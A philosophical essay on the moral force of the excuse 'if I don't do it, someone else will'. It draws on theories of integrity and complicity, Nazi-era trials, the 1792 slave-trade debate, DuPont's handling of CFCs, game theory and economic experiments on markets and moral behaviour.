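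This works only if the harm has a fixed end date. If a rival would dig the same coal a year later and finish a year later, delay mostly postpones the harm. Delay still has value if something such as a ban might intervene. A 10 per cent chance that a lasting ban arrives before the rival starts lowers p from 0.9 to 0.81, and refusing again prevents 2.8 units. Delay can also do damage, as the long wait for a vaccine against group A streptococcus did, so its value depends on the product's benefits as well as its harms.

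Influence on others is the hardest part to estimate. If a refusal has a 2 per cent chance of leading to an agreement that prevents 1,000 units of harm, that adds 20 to the case for refusing and turns a loss of 8 into a gain of 12. But a company that goes ahead may claim a 2 per cent chance of reforming its industry from within, and the two claims cancel out. Since nobody can measure such small chances directly, each side should have to say whom it expects to influence, and how. The agent's prominence gives some indication of its influence. Glover thought it could matter enormously if someone like Bertrand Russell broke with the crowd, whereas most people attract little attention. In this respect, an industry's leading company is closer to Russell than to the obscure scientist, because more people would notice its refusal.

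## Integrity and complicity

Suppose a weapons scientist works through these calculations honestly and concludes that turning down a job would prevent no harm. Many people would still think he had good reason to refuse, and some would think it wrong to accept. Anyone who thinks it wrong has to reject premise 3 and explain what makes accepting wrong other than its outcome.

### George the chemist

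Bernard Williams described such a scientist in 1973, in his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. According to the University of Notre Dame's summary, *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”*, his health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research. The older chemist isn't keen on it either, but says the laboratory will carry on without George and the job would otherwise go to a rival with no scruples, who would pursue the research more eagerly.

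If the older man is right, refusing makes things worse, because the research goes faster and George's family stays poor. A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, would tell George to accept. Williams doubted that this was the right answer. He objected first to what he called negative responsibility, the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) explains his complaint that this makes us responsible for what other people do. If George refused, he would be responsible for the research his more enthusiastic rival did in his place.

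Williams's other objection concerned integrity, the connection between a person's actions and his convictions. People build their lives around commitments, and George's opposition to these weapons is one of his. Under utilitarianism, that opposition counts as one preference among many, and George must set it aside whenever other people's choices mean that acting against it would produce a better outcome. In this case, George would have to help make nerve gas because a stranger is eager to make it. Williams thought that a person who had to live this way would lose that connection.

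An obvious objection is that George preserves his integrity at other people's expense. If the rival perfects a weapon two years sooner than George would have, George's integrity does not help the people it kills. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, reports that some philosophers consider it squeamish or self-indulgent to care more about one's own wrongs than about other people's. Williams later replied that this is true of someone who refuses in order to think well of himself, but not of someone who refuses because he finds nerve gas appalling, since his concern is with the nerve gas. That is a fair defence of George's character, but it does not help the victims. Williams also did not think integrity should always take priority, since he accepted that Jim should probably shoot one villager to save nineteen.

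Integrity is also of limited use against the replaceability argument because it depends on what the agent already believes. George's rival has no scruples, so he can take the job without betraying any. An appeal to integrity can explain why George might refuse even if refusing does no good, but it doesn't show that someone willing to make the weapons does wrong. A critic needs a theory of complicity to show that. Complicity is responsibility for a wrong through knowingly contributing to what others do.

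### Kutz and the bombing of Dresden

In February 1945 British and American aircraft bombed Dresden and started a firestorm. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, says the raids probably killed 35,000 people, though a commission of historians later put the toll at no more than 25,000. About 8,000 airmen took part, and one crew fewer would have made practically no difference. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz considers the bombing inhumane and militarily worthless. According to Levine, Kutz uses the case to question two common assumptions: that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. If both were true, almost none of the airmen would be accountable for the firestorm.

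Kutz therefore rejects both assumptions. According to his "Complicity Principle", people who intentionally take part in a collective wrong are accountable for what the group does, regardless of how much difference they make individually. They must have a "participatory intention", meaning they intend to do their part in something a group does together. A navigator who plots the course to Dresden intends to help bomb it, even if he would rather be at home. Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of a book first published in 2000, treats this intention as the threshold for being accountable at all. The intention alone doesn't settle how much blame each airman deserves, which may depend on what he knew and whether he wanted the raid to succeed.

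The airmen all flew, so none of them was waiting to replace another. But the principle also applies to replaceable people, because it doesn't depend on what would have happened without them. It applies to a worker who assembles bombs for an unjust war even if a hundred other people applied for the job.

Kutz's principle is harder to apply to outside suppliers. An exporter who sells tear gas for the money need not intend to play any part in policing Hong Kong. The principle fits Dow more easily, since its president said the company supported the government's goals in Vietnam. It therefore seems to apply more clearly to a supplier that believes in the cause than to one that cares only about being paid, which is an awkward result. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* proposes that people may instead be complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they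 work for. That would cover an employee who dislikes the firm's aims, but it doesn't obviously cover a separate company that just fills an order.

### Degrees of complicity

Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, define complicity as a causal, or potentially causal, contribution to someone else's wrongdoing. Unlike Kutz, they think an act that could never affect the wrong is not complicity, though it might be bad for another reason. They include "potentially" because they judge contributions by what people could have expected beforehand. georgia15, in *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, quotes their example of a firing squad. Four marksmen hit the prisoner's heart at the same moment, so each could say the prisoner would have died anyway. But any of them would have made the difference if the other three guns had jammed. Lepora and Goodin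 also doubt that the airmen at Dresden made no difference, since a bomber usually kills some people whom no other aircraft would have hit.

They grade blame by four factors: how bad the main wrong is (B), how responsible the contributor is (R), how much the contributor adds (C), and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose (S). Reagle, in *What is complicity?*, gives their formula as

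blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S).

Responsibility depends on whether the contributor acted voluntarily and knew, or should have known, what the act would contribute to. Duress therefore reduces responsibility, but the presence of a rival willing to do the same thing does not.

Lepora and Goodin score an accomplice's blame as (R × B × C) + (R × S), where R is responsibility for the contributing act, B is the badness of the wrong, C is the contribution to it and S is the degree to which the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Replaceability affects C, which depends partly on centrality, the likelihood that this particular contribution is necessary for the wrong. If a rival is 90 per cent likely to step in, the original supplier's contribution has only a 10 per cent chance of being necessary. Suppose that R is 1, B is 10 and C depends on centrality alone. A supplier who doesn't share the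 buyer's aims scores 10 if irreplaceable and 1 if the rival is available. If the supplier does share those aims and S is 3, the scores are 13 and 4. The numbers are invented to illustrate how a likely rival can greatly reduce blame without removing it.

C also depends on how close the act is to the wrong, whether anyone can reverse its effects, and whether the contributor helped plan it. An easily replaceable technician who arms a bomb is closer to the killing than the only geologist able to find the ore. Lepora and Goodin compare a scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb with one who does technical work on it purely for pay and to someone else's specification. They think both are complicit. George would be like the second scientist if he took the job.

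The formula has trouble if the rival is certain to step in, because centrality is then zero and a supplier who doesn't care what the buyer does with the goods may get little or no blame. Lepora and Goodin can reply that nobody is ever quite certain of this beforehand. But someone who thinks it wrong to sell poison gas to murderers even when another seller is waiting probably doesn't think so because the other seller might not make the sale.

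### Gardner's arms dealer

Gardner, who also thinks complicity requires causation, answers that case with the example of someone who lends tools to a burglar, who uses them to break into a house but could have got in without them. The lender is complicit because the tools did help. English law similarly requires that help actually assist the criminal, but not that the crime would have failed without it.

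An arms dealer who says that someone else would have made the sale is treating his own sale and the rival's prevented sale as if they cancelled out. Gardner denies that they do, because the dealer has to answer for his own sales in a way that he doesn't have to answer for his rival's. The dealer can still offer the prevented sale as a justification, but Gardner holds that a fact justifies an action only if it was among the person's reasons for acting. The dealer would therefore be justified on this ground only if he sold the weapons in order to stop the rival from selling them, but dealers normally sell weapons to make money.

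It is hard to see how anyone could meet this condition if the replacement would do the same thing. There is no point in selling a crate of rifles to stop someone else from selling an identical crate. Selling to stop a rival makes sense only if the rival would do something worse. If Gardner's argument works, it therefore defeats the argument that someone else would do the same thing, but leaves open the argument that someone else would do something worse.

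Many philosophers would object that motives affect how we should judge a person, not whether the act was permissible. A surgeon who saves a patient purely for the fee has done nothing wrong. Likewise, if a greedy dealer's sale keeps out a far more dangerous seller, it may be good that he made it. I think this objection limits what Gardner can show about permissibility, but he is right that the greedy dealer can't claim credit for a benefit he wasn't trying to produce.

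### Eichmann and the courts

Adolf Eichmann, an SS officer, organised the transport of Jews from across Europe to the death camps. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, he claimed that almost anybody could have taken his place. The philosopher Hannah Arendt reported on the trial, and in the *Epilogue* to *Eichmann in Jerusalem* she wrote the speech she thought the judges should have given. In it, the judges tell Eichmann that even if eighty million Germans had done as he did, this would not have excused him, and that in any case eighty million had not done so. They say there is "an abyss" between what he did and what others might have done. The judges also reject the idea that he merely went along with the policy, because "in politics obedience and support are the same".

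Arendt (2023), in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, an essay from 1964, accepts that "someone else would have done it" is true in one sense. Anyone studying how a bureaucracy works has to treat officials as cogs, and a bureaucracy can replace any cog without changing. But a court tries a person, and if the defendant says he was only a cog, it will ask why he became one and why he stayed. Wagner (2016), in *The Ethics of Eichmann's Defense*, quotes her comparison with a criminal who cites crime statistics and says somebody had to commit that day's expected crimes. The statistics may be accurate, but they don't explain why he committed a crime.

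Arendt explains why replaceability is irrelevant to guilt, but she doesn't show that a replaceable official causes as many deaths as an irreplaceable one. Eichmann may not have been easily replaceable. Later historians have described him as a committed Nazi who took pride in his work, and a less energetic official might have deported fewer people.

Criminal law generally doesn't accept as a defence that someone else would have committed the same crime. Courts ask what the defendant did and intended. If they allowed the defence, a gang could protect all its members by recruiting one more person than the crime required. The defence would also be easy to invent and hard to disprove, because it concerns a crime that nobody committed. These reasons are partly practical, so they don't settle the moral question, but they explain why a court can convict everyone in a group that had more willing members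 than it needed.

Judges have come closest to accepting "someone else would have done it" as a defence in cases of duress. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helped to shoot hundreds of prisoners from Srebrenica in July 1995. He said he had refused at first and that his comrades would have killed him if he had persisted. In 1997 the appeals chamber of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, by three votes to two, that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people. Antonio Cassese, one of the dissenting judges, thought it could be if others would have killed the victims anyway. His reasoning is plausible, since Erdemović's death would have saved nobody. But it relied on the threat to Erdemović's life, so a soldier who had joined in freely could not have used the same argument.

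### Staying in order to do less harm

Some people who work for a terrible regime claim they stay because their replacement would be worse. Franz Schlegelberger, who ran the German Ministry of Justice in 1941 and 1942, told the Nuernberg Military Tribunal, an American court, that he had feared "a worse man would take his place". The tribunal found much truth in this. After Schlegelberger resigned, his successor Otto Thierack let the police take over much of the justice system, and they murdered untold thousands of Jews and political prisoners.

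The tribunal convicted Schlegelberger anyway. To keep Hitler's favour and hold off the police, he had used the courts to persecute Jews and Poles and to destroy political opposition. He had also quashed a case against a policeman, and Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, thanked him for it. The judges thought it a poor excuse that his courts had killed fewer people than the police later did. Famous Trials' *A Commentary on the Justice Trial* adds that the judges thought a man of his stature had made the regime more credible by staying in office. A worse replacement was waiting, but Schlegelberger had kept him out by doing much of what the regime wanted.

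Arendt was suspicious of everyone who used the lesser-evil defence. She wrote that "those who choose the lesser evil forget very quickly that they chose evil", and that the Nazis exploited the argument by introducing anti-Jewish measures gradually, so that officials could accept each one to avoid something worse. In *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, Luban (2022) tests her view on two lawyers who stayed. Helmuth James von Moltke worked in military intelligence, where he argued against breaches of the laws of war until the regime arrested and later executed him. He is an easy case, because his job largely consisted of trying to restrain the army and Luban finds no sign that his legal work contributed to any crime.

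Bernhard Lösener is a harder case. He joined the Nazi Party out of conviction, became the Interior Ministry's specialist on Jewish matters and helped draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which took away Jews' citizenship. He later said he had stayed to limit the persecution, and he did fight for clauses that exempted some people with partly Jewish ancestry. Luban thinks he probably saved lives, perhaps thousands, but doubts some of his claims. Lösener assumed that a fanatic would have replaced him, though the superior who would have chosen his successor was partly on his side. His estimates of how many people he had saved relied on official categories that often gave no protection. He also said little about what else he did during his ten years in the post. Luban thinks Lösener did real harm and real good, and that neither cancels the other.

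Luban concludes that Arendt was too strict and that staying can be right, but only for people who keep resisting and have enough room for manoeuvre, which usually requires allies. Prince, in *Response*, would also allow staying if the good is urgent enough and the person doesn't start to confuse reducing evil with committing a moderate amount of it. *Legal Ethics in Authoritarian Legality*, a reply to Luban by Leora Bilsky and Natalie Davidson, argues that he focuses too much on individuals and should look at the structure they worked in. The worry is reasonable in Lösener's case, since a lawyer who wins a narrower definition of a Jew has still helped the state write an enforceable one.

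Oskar Schindler, MacAskill's example, is the strongest counterexample to any blanket rule against such work. He belonged to the Nazi Party and went to occupied Poland to make money, as other profiteers did. But he later spent his fortune on bribes and on food for his Jewish workers, which is good evidence that he meant to protect them. That intention satisfies Gardner's condition that the good an agent cites must be among his reasons for acting.

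The same test applies to George if he takes the weapons job because his rival is keener. If he worked as hard as the rival would have, his private regrets would make no difference to anyone. To reduce harm, he would have to do the research more slowly or steer it towards something less harmful, and he would need enough freedom in the laboratory to do so. Otherwise he would be taking the job for the salary, which his family's situation might partly excuse.

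What a person has to do to stay also matters. Schindler had to supply an army and flatter its officers, whereas Schlegelberger had to sign orders that sent people to their deaths. Prominence also counts against staying, because outsiders see a prominent person's public support but not their private resistance. Luban describes how Friedrich Reck, a conservative who hated Hitler and died in Dachau, used his diary to accuse even Moltke of having given the regime cover. Schindler, a little-known manufacturer, could add much less to the regime's respectability.

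Someone who stays for good reasons may stay on after they no longer apply. James Thomson, who left the US government over the Vietnam War, called this the "effectiveness trap": officials keep quiet about one decision to preserve their influence over the next, and may never use that influence. They can partly guard against this by deciding beforehand what would make them leave and telling someone who will hold them to it. Schlegelberger eventually resigned because the cruelty had become too much for him, but the tribunal found that he had left too late.

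## When every competitor says the same

Schlegelberger and Lösener each said that a worse man would replace him, but the men who might have replaced them were not saying the same about them. Competing companies and governments often do say this about each other. Each is likely to take the other's place, and both may be telling the truth.

Suppose two firms can each hold back from a dangerous product or go ahead with it. The first number in each cell shows how good the outcome is for firm A, and the second shows how good it is for firm B.

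| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes ahead | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by going ahead. A therefore does better by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both go ahead and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Parfit called reasoning of this kind collectively self-defeating.

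Each firm can truthfully say that its rival will go ahead even if it refuses, but refusing still makes a substantial difference. If A refuses while B goes ahead, A gets 0 instead of 1 and B gets 4 instead of 1. A can fairly complain about its own loss, but that is the argument from ruin rather than the argument from harmless substitution. The payoffs also exclude harm to the public. A's refusal halves that harm if two firms selling the product do twice the harm of one, but may not reduce it at all if B takes over A's customers.

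Real firms can also try to change what their rivals do, an option the table omits. Since each firm prefers 3 to 1, each has a reason to want a law or agreement that would stop both.

### When trust is enough

Now suppose a firm that goes ahead alone gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the only company selling a dangerous product attracts all the lawsuits. A now does better by holding back if B holds back, since 3 is more than 2, but still does better by going ahead if B goes ahead. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, in which each firm wants to do whatever the other does and both do best if both hold back.

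Game theorists also call this kind of game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them could leave and catch a hare. *Stag hunt*, a Wikipedia article, notes that "assurance game" often means a version in which neither choice is safer, as is the case with these numbers. If p is the chance that B holds back, A can expect 3p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from going ahead. Holding back is therefore better if p is more than one half.

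In the original table, going ahead is worth 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always 1 more than holding back. Trust doesn't help there, since a firm certain that its rival will hold back has just as much reason to go ahead as one certain that its rival won't.

The remedy therefore depends on which game the rivals are playing. The three companies described earlier, which each built a dangerous product only because they expected the others to, were in an assurance game. Their defence rested on a prediction that a credible promise or an inspection could have changed. In a prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs. With the numbers above, any penalty greater than 1 for going ahead would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

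Repetition can deter cheating as a penalty would. Suppose the firms face the same choice every year, and each holds back until the other cheats, then goes ahead every year after that. A firm that cheats gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year, so it benefits only if it values each year less than a third as much as the year before. This deterrent fails if the rivals can't detect cheating, or if a one-year lead is enough to win permanently.

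### Promising to stop if others do

A firm that is unwilling to stop first can still make a conditional commitment to stop if named others do. Suppose A makes this commitment and B believes it. If B holds back, A will too and B gets 3, but if B goes ahead, A will too and B gets 1. B should therefore hold back, even in a prisoner's dilemma.

If A makes the promise, it gives up only the chance of getting 4 by going ahead while B holds back. It never ends up with 0, as long as it can see what B is doing in time to respond. A firm that refuses to make the promise therefore can't explain its refusal by a fear of being left behind, unless it doubts that it could tell whether its competitor had really stopped.

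That doubt is often reasonable. The pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949 depended on countries being able to detect each other's hydrogen bomb tests from a distance. A badly worded promise can also achieve nothing. If two firms each promise to stop once the other *has stopped*, both will wait forever, so they need to agree on a common date. If a firm will stop only if every competitor in the world joins, the least scrupulous competitor can keep it from stopping by refusing to join.

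### Hobbes on going first

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the best case for refusing to go first. He imagined people living without a government, each with a right to do anything that might help them survive. He thought they should be willing to give up this right for the sake of peace, but only "when others are so too". Someone who gave it up alone would "expose himself to prey".

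This argument is strong because it doesn't rely on premise 3. Hobbes's reason is that nobody has to make a sacrifice that destroys them and brings no peace. A state facing an armed and hostile neighbour has some justification for saying this.

But Hobbes's first law of nature is that everyone ought to "endeavour Peace" as far as they have any hope of obtaining it, and they may turn to war only when they cannot. He adds in a later chapter that people who break the rules despite having enough security that others will keep them are seeking war. Hobbes therefore excuses someone for not going first, but he also gives that person a duty to seek a rule that binds everybody and to obey it once it exists.

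Hobbes was also writing about people who might be killed. A company that would lose a tenth of its sales is not prey in his sense, though the comparison is stronger for one that would go bankrupt. In *Leviathan*, he says people may lawfully rely on their own strength if there is no power "great enough for our security". Two companies in the same country already live under such a power and can ask it to restrain them both. Governments have no power above them, so the excuse fits them better than it fits companies, and it fits companies best when their rivals are abroad.

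Even for governments, Hobbes permits more than most people would accept. He thought nothing was unjust where there was no common power, which would allow people to harm bystanders as well as enemies. Someone who thinks bystanders have rights can agree that a state need not disarm in front of an armed rival and still deny that it may harm bystanders to keep up.

### The slave trade debate of 1792

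On 2 April 1792, William Wilberforce moved in Britain's Parliament to abolish the British slave trade, and William Pitt, the prime minister, supported him. Pitt said the objection that other nations would carry on the trade if Britain gave it up was seldom stated openly but had a very wide influence. He imagined the trade's defenders calling themselves friends of humanity but saying that "the French will not abolish, the Dutch will not abolish", so Britain should wait until they did.

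Pitt asked how anyone would ever end the trade "if every nation is thus prudentially to wait" for all the others. He argued that the French and the Dutch had a better right to point to Britain than Britain had to point to them, because Britain was more deeply involved in the trade than any other country. If Britain studied the evidence and then carried on, it would give them their excuse and would have "to answer for their crimes, as well as our own". He also rejected premise 3 outright, saying that if the trade was even a thousandth part as criminal as he believed, Britain should give it up even if every other country kept it.

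He also disputed premise 1. He thought France was unlikely to expand its trade, because a slave revolt had broken out in Saint-Domingue, the colony that had taken three quarters of the slaves bought for French colonies. He didn't think the Portuguese, Dutch and Spanish would "rush further into it", and he doubted they could find the £1.5 million to £2 million they would need to buy the 30,000 or 40,000 people whom British ships carried each year. If they did, they would have to take the money out of other trades, which British merchants could then enter.

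The Commons voted 193 to 125 to add the word "gradually" to the motion to abolish the slave trade, as the home secretary, Henry Dundas, had proposed, and then passed the amended motion 230 to 85. British ships went on trading in slaves until 1807. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, quotes an Edinburgh plaque's claim that more than half a million enslaved Africans crossed the Atlantic because of the delay, though not everyone accepts its account of Dundas's role.

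In *The Volume and Structure of the Transatlantic Slave Trade*, Eltis (2001) estimated how many people each country's ships took from Africa. The table gives his figures in thousands. Most of the people in the British figure for the second period were taken before abolition.

| Ships | 1776–1800 | 1801–1825 |
|---|---|---|
| British | 741 | 257 |
| French | 420 | 218 |
| Portuguese | 626 | 872 |
| Spanish | 9 | 205 |
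| All nations | 1,921 | 1,645 |

British ships took about 484,000 fewer people in the second period, and Portuguese and Spanish ships took about 442,000 more. That increase equals about nine tenths of the British decline, but some of it may have replaced French trade, which also shrank. Planters in Cuba and Brazil were also expanding quickly and would probably have bought more slaves whatever Britain did. The total fell by about 14 per cent, which suggests that replacement was large but incomplete.

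Pitt's forecast about Portugal and Spain was wrong, at least over the following decades. Eltis estimates that Portuguese vessels took more than 1.9 million people from Africa between 1811 and 1855. The defenders of the trade were therefore largely right about premise 1, and the case for abolition had to rest on Pitt's other replies.

He was closer to the truth about Britain's influence, although it worked more through money and force than through example. Britain paid Spain £400,000 under an 1817 treaty in which Spain agreed to end its slave trade. Britain also sent warships to stop slave ships off the African coast, and Brazil finally suppressed its trade in 1850, after the Royal Navy had begun seizing slave ships in Brazilian waters. Britain could hardly have demanded any of this while its own merchants were still trading slaves, so although going first didn't end the trade, it was probably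 necessary for the agreements that helped end it.

### DuPont and CFCs

The American company DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, foam and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet rays that can cause skin cancer. DuPont disputed the theory but promised to stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed that they endangered health.

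The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and European governments mostly did not follow. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the world market because their country acted alone. Firms that object to acting alone have this kind of loss in mind, but European firms did not necessarily replace the missing CFCs. CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price, so companies mostly made them near their customers, and many Americans had stopped buying CFC sprays. By DuPont's own account, restrictions by the United States and some other countries brought world production down, and it stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983.

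From 1980 to 1986, according to Smith (1998), who studied the ethics of DuPont's strategy, the company led the industry's opposition to further controls on CFCs and argued that any new ones should be international. In the early 1980s it also stopped spending money on substitutes. Richard Heckert, who later became its chairman, explained that substitutes could never compete because they cost more than CFCs. This fairly describes a prisoner's dilemma, since a company that switched alone would lose its customers to one that didn't. That was a reason to ask for a common rule, but for several years DuPont mostly argued that nobody needed one.

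In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont's scientists found that continued growth in CFC production would cause serious damage in almost every scenario they tested. In September 1986 the company announced that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective" and called for a treaty to limit emissions worldwide. But it still opposed going first, and Greenpeace's *Du Pont* quotes it telling Congress in 1987 that there was no immediate crisis "that demands unilateral regulation".

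DuPont changed its mind partly for commercial reasons. It was better placed than most rivals to develop substitutes, which it expected to sell for five to ten times as much as the most common CFCs. But customers would pay those prices only if governments took the cheaper CFCs off the market. Maxwell and Briscoe add that DuPont's support depended on assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

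The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 dealt with both parts of the problem. It worked like a conditional commitment, because it would take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. It also required members to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed out, which made staying out less profitable and so lowered the 4 in the table.

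When three senators reminded DuPont of its old promise, Heckert replied in early March 1988 that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. Later that month, after an international panel found that ozone was already thinning over populated areas, the company announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply and now considered the treaty's 50 per cent cut too weak. The company gave no date for ending production, though Glas, who headed the division that made CFCs, mentioned the turn of the century in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* and urged all nations to ratify the treaty faster.

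Although DuPont announced its decision alone, it stopped making CFCs along with other producers. It was still making them in 1995, and it called "a unilateral decision to cease production" irresponsible because governments and customers still needed some. By then it no longer cited competition, and it could not have claimed that stopping would ruin it, since it had written that stopping would have no meaningful effect on its finances. The common rule eventually worked. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* puts the reduction in ozone-depleting substances at 98 per cent by 2010. But CFCs were an unusually easy case, because there were few large producers and the biggest of them expected to sell substitutes at a profit.

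### A test of good faith

A firm that blames its competitors implies that it would rather everyone stopped than everyone carried on. A rule that binds everyone would achieve this, so the obvious test is whether the firm supports one. If it lobbies against every such rule, either it doesn't think its conduct is very harmful or it hopes to profit while others hold back. It might be able to defend the first position, but only with evidence about the harm, not by pointing to its competitors. Arms makers failed this test when they opposed almost every proposal to limit armaments, as the Nye Committee found.

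A firm can oppose a particular rule in good faith, because the rule may be impossible to enforce or may bind only one country's firms. But a sincere firm should be able to say which rule it would accept, who would have to join, and what it would do once they did.

A firm can easily support common rules in general terms, especially if it expects nobody to adopt them. Insisting that the whole world agree first can delay a rule as effectively as open opposition, and DuPont's position before 1986 is hard to distinguish from that tactic. A firm gives better evidence of its support when it accepts constraints on itself, such as by opening its plants to inspectors, making a public conditional commitment, or backing limits on the product it hopes to sell next. DuPont did poorly on the last of these. Some of its substitutes, HCFCs, also damaged ozone, though much less than CFCs, and in 1990 it argued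 against a ban on them. Congress restricted them anyway. Meanwhile, AT&T, IBM and other electronics companies had agreed to share what they learned about cleaning circuit boards without CFCs, so that anyone could copy it.

A firm can pass the test and still expect to make money from the rule, as DuPont did. The test is about whether competition is the real obstacle, and it applies equally to the AI companies that now call for common rules. Whether a firm that passes may carry on in the meantime depends on what it is doing and what would happen if it stopped. Few people would excuse a Liverpool slave trader of 1792 who sincerely petitioned for a treaty between all the trading nations but kept buying people while he waited for it.

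## Experiments on the replacement excuse

Experiments can't settle whether a particular firm is sincere when it blames its competitors, but they can test whether people who would refuse to do harm on their own become willing once someone else is ready to do it. Economists call the thought "if I don't do it, someone else will" the replacement excuse, or the replacement logic. It need not be a pretext, since a participant who sincerely believes premise 3, that conduct is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse, would behave the same way.

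### The mouse experiment

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment in Science in which people in Bonn could earn money by agreeing to the death of a healthy mouse. Participants first watched a video of mice dying from gas. Of 124 people who decided alone, 57 (46 per cent) accepted €10. Others bargained in pairs, a "buyer" and a "seller", over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 26 of 36 sellers (72 per cent) were willing to accept €10 or less at least once. In a larger market, the price of a mouse's life fell sharply.

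The university's announcement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), suggested that traders in large markets may tell themselves "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will". But the paired traders could not have used this excuse, because either could save the mouse by refusing. Even in the larger market the excuse had limited force, because nobody could trade more than once. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) points out that in any pair who trade under this limit, at least one could have reduced the number of trades by holding back. It also cites evidence that competition can lower prices without changing anyone's morals.

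A more basic problem with comparing individuals and pairs is that individuals decided once, while traders had ten chances to give in. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) reports a similar experiment in Zurich with 404 decision-makers. Anyone who accepted a share of 20 Swiss francs cancelled a 60-franc donation for leprosy surgery in India. When everyone decided only once, 41.2 per cent of people outside the market and 41.8 per cent of traders accepted 10 francs or less. With ten rounds, the figures were 69.4 and 74.5 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Repetition therefore explained most of the apparent effect of markets, partly because the method counted each person's most selfish round. Judged by their median round, about 57 per cent of each group accepted 10 francs or less.

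Bartling and colleagues also removed some smaller differences between the individuals' and traders' tasks in the Bonn experiment. Individuals there could either take or refuse €10 for themselves, while traders had 21 ways to divide €20 with another person.

Ziegler and colleagues also held the number of rounds constant, but still found a market effect. Over four rounds, 59 per cent of people deciding alone cancelled a charitable donation at least once in return for its value or less, compared with 89 per cent in a market where each person could trade once per round. The two teams disagree about what to compare the market with. When Zurich participants outside the market chose money, a silent partner was paid too, just as a trade pays both traders. Ziegler and colleagues defend using a simpler choice between money for oneself and harm to others, because people have clearer moral views about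 it. With that comparison, part of the effect they found may come from sharing the money with someone else.

### Groups in which one person is enough

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested the excuse more directly. They put 128 people into groups of eight, gave each group eight mice, and offered each person €10. If even one person took the money, all eight mice died. In these groups 58.6 per cent took it, compared with 46.0 per cent of 124 people who decided alone about one mouse, and every group lost its mice. (The individuals match those of the 2013 study in both number and result, so they are probably the same people.)

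Strictly speaking, nobody in these groups replaced anybody else. All eight people could take €10, and the same mice would die whether one person took it or all eight did. This is closer to two gunmen firing at the same moment than to an assassin with a backup.

Participants also overestimated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome. Half of them put the chance that all seven others would refuse above 10 per cent, when it was about 0.2 per cent. At 10 per cent, taking the money kills an expected 0.8 mice, nearly as many as the one mouse at stake for someone deciding alone. The experiment therefore probably understates how willing people are to cause harm when they know that their choice makes no difference.

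Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9 per cent of participants would have killed eight mice for €10 if the decision had been theirs alone, which would mean that the group had a very large effect. The estimate assumes that people's expectations of others don't depend on how much they themselves care about mice. If people who care less also expect others to care less, the estimate exaggerates the effect.

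A second experiment replaced the mice with a donation to a charity for children with cancer. When deciding alone, 39.7 per cent of people took €10 rather than have the experimenters donate €15. In groups of eight, where one person taking the money cancelled the whole €120 donation, 58.3 per cent took it. In another version, the members of 30 groups decided in turn, each knowing what earlier members had chosen. About 32 per cent took the money while the donation was intact, compared with about 95 per cent after someone had already cancelled it.

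That last figure comes closest to a pure test of premise 3, because refusing could no longer help anyone, and hardly anybody refused. When people chose simultaneously, about 18 per cent of those who put their chance of being decisive at zero still turned down the money, though in the charity version this was only three people out of 17. Those who refused seem to have thought that taking the money was wrong regardless of the outcome.

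Experience made people more selfish. When the groups that decided in sequence played again, the share of first movers who took the money rose from 43 to 77 per cent. Most of those who had declined it the first time had seen someone later in the sequence destroy the donation anyway.

### Who trades when anyone can fill the gap

A market can produce the same harm without anyone using the excuse. Suppose nine of ten firms have scruples about a product and one has none. If each firm can supply only a tenth of the market, refusals by the nine could cut sales by 90 per cent, but if any firm can supply the whole market, the one without scruples will fill every order. The least scrupulous trader then determines how much is sold, which Ziegler and colleagues call market selection. Under the replacement logic, the other nine see that their refusals achieve nothing and start selling too. Total sales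 are the same either way, so researchers have to look at who is trading to tell the two apart.

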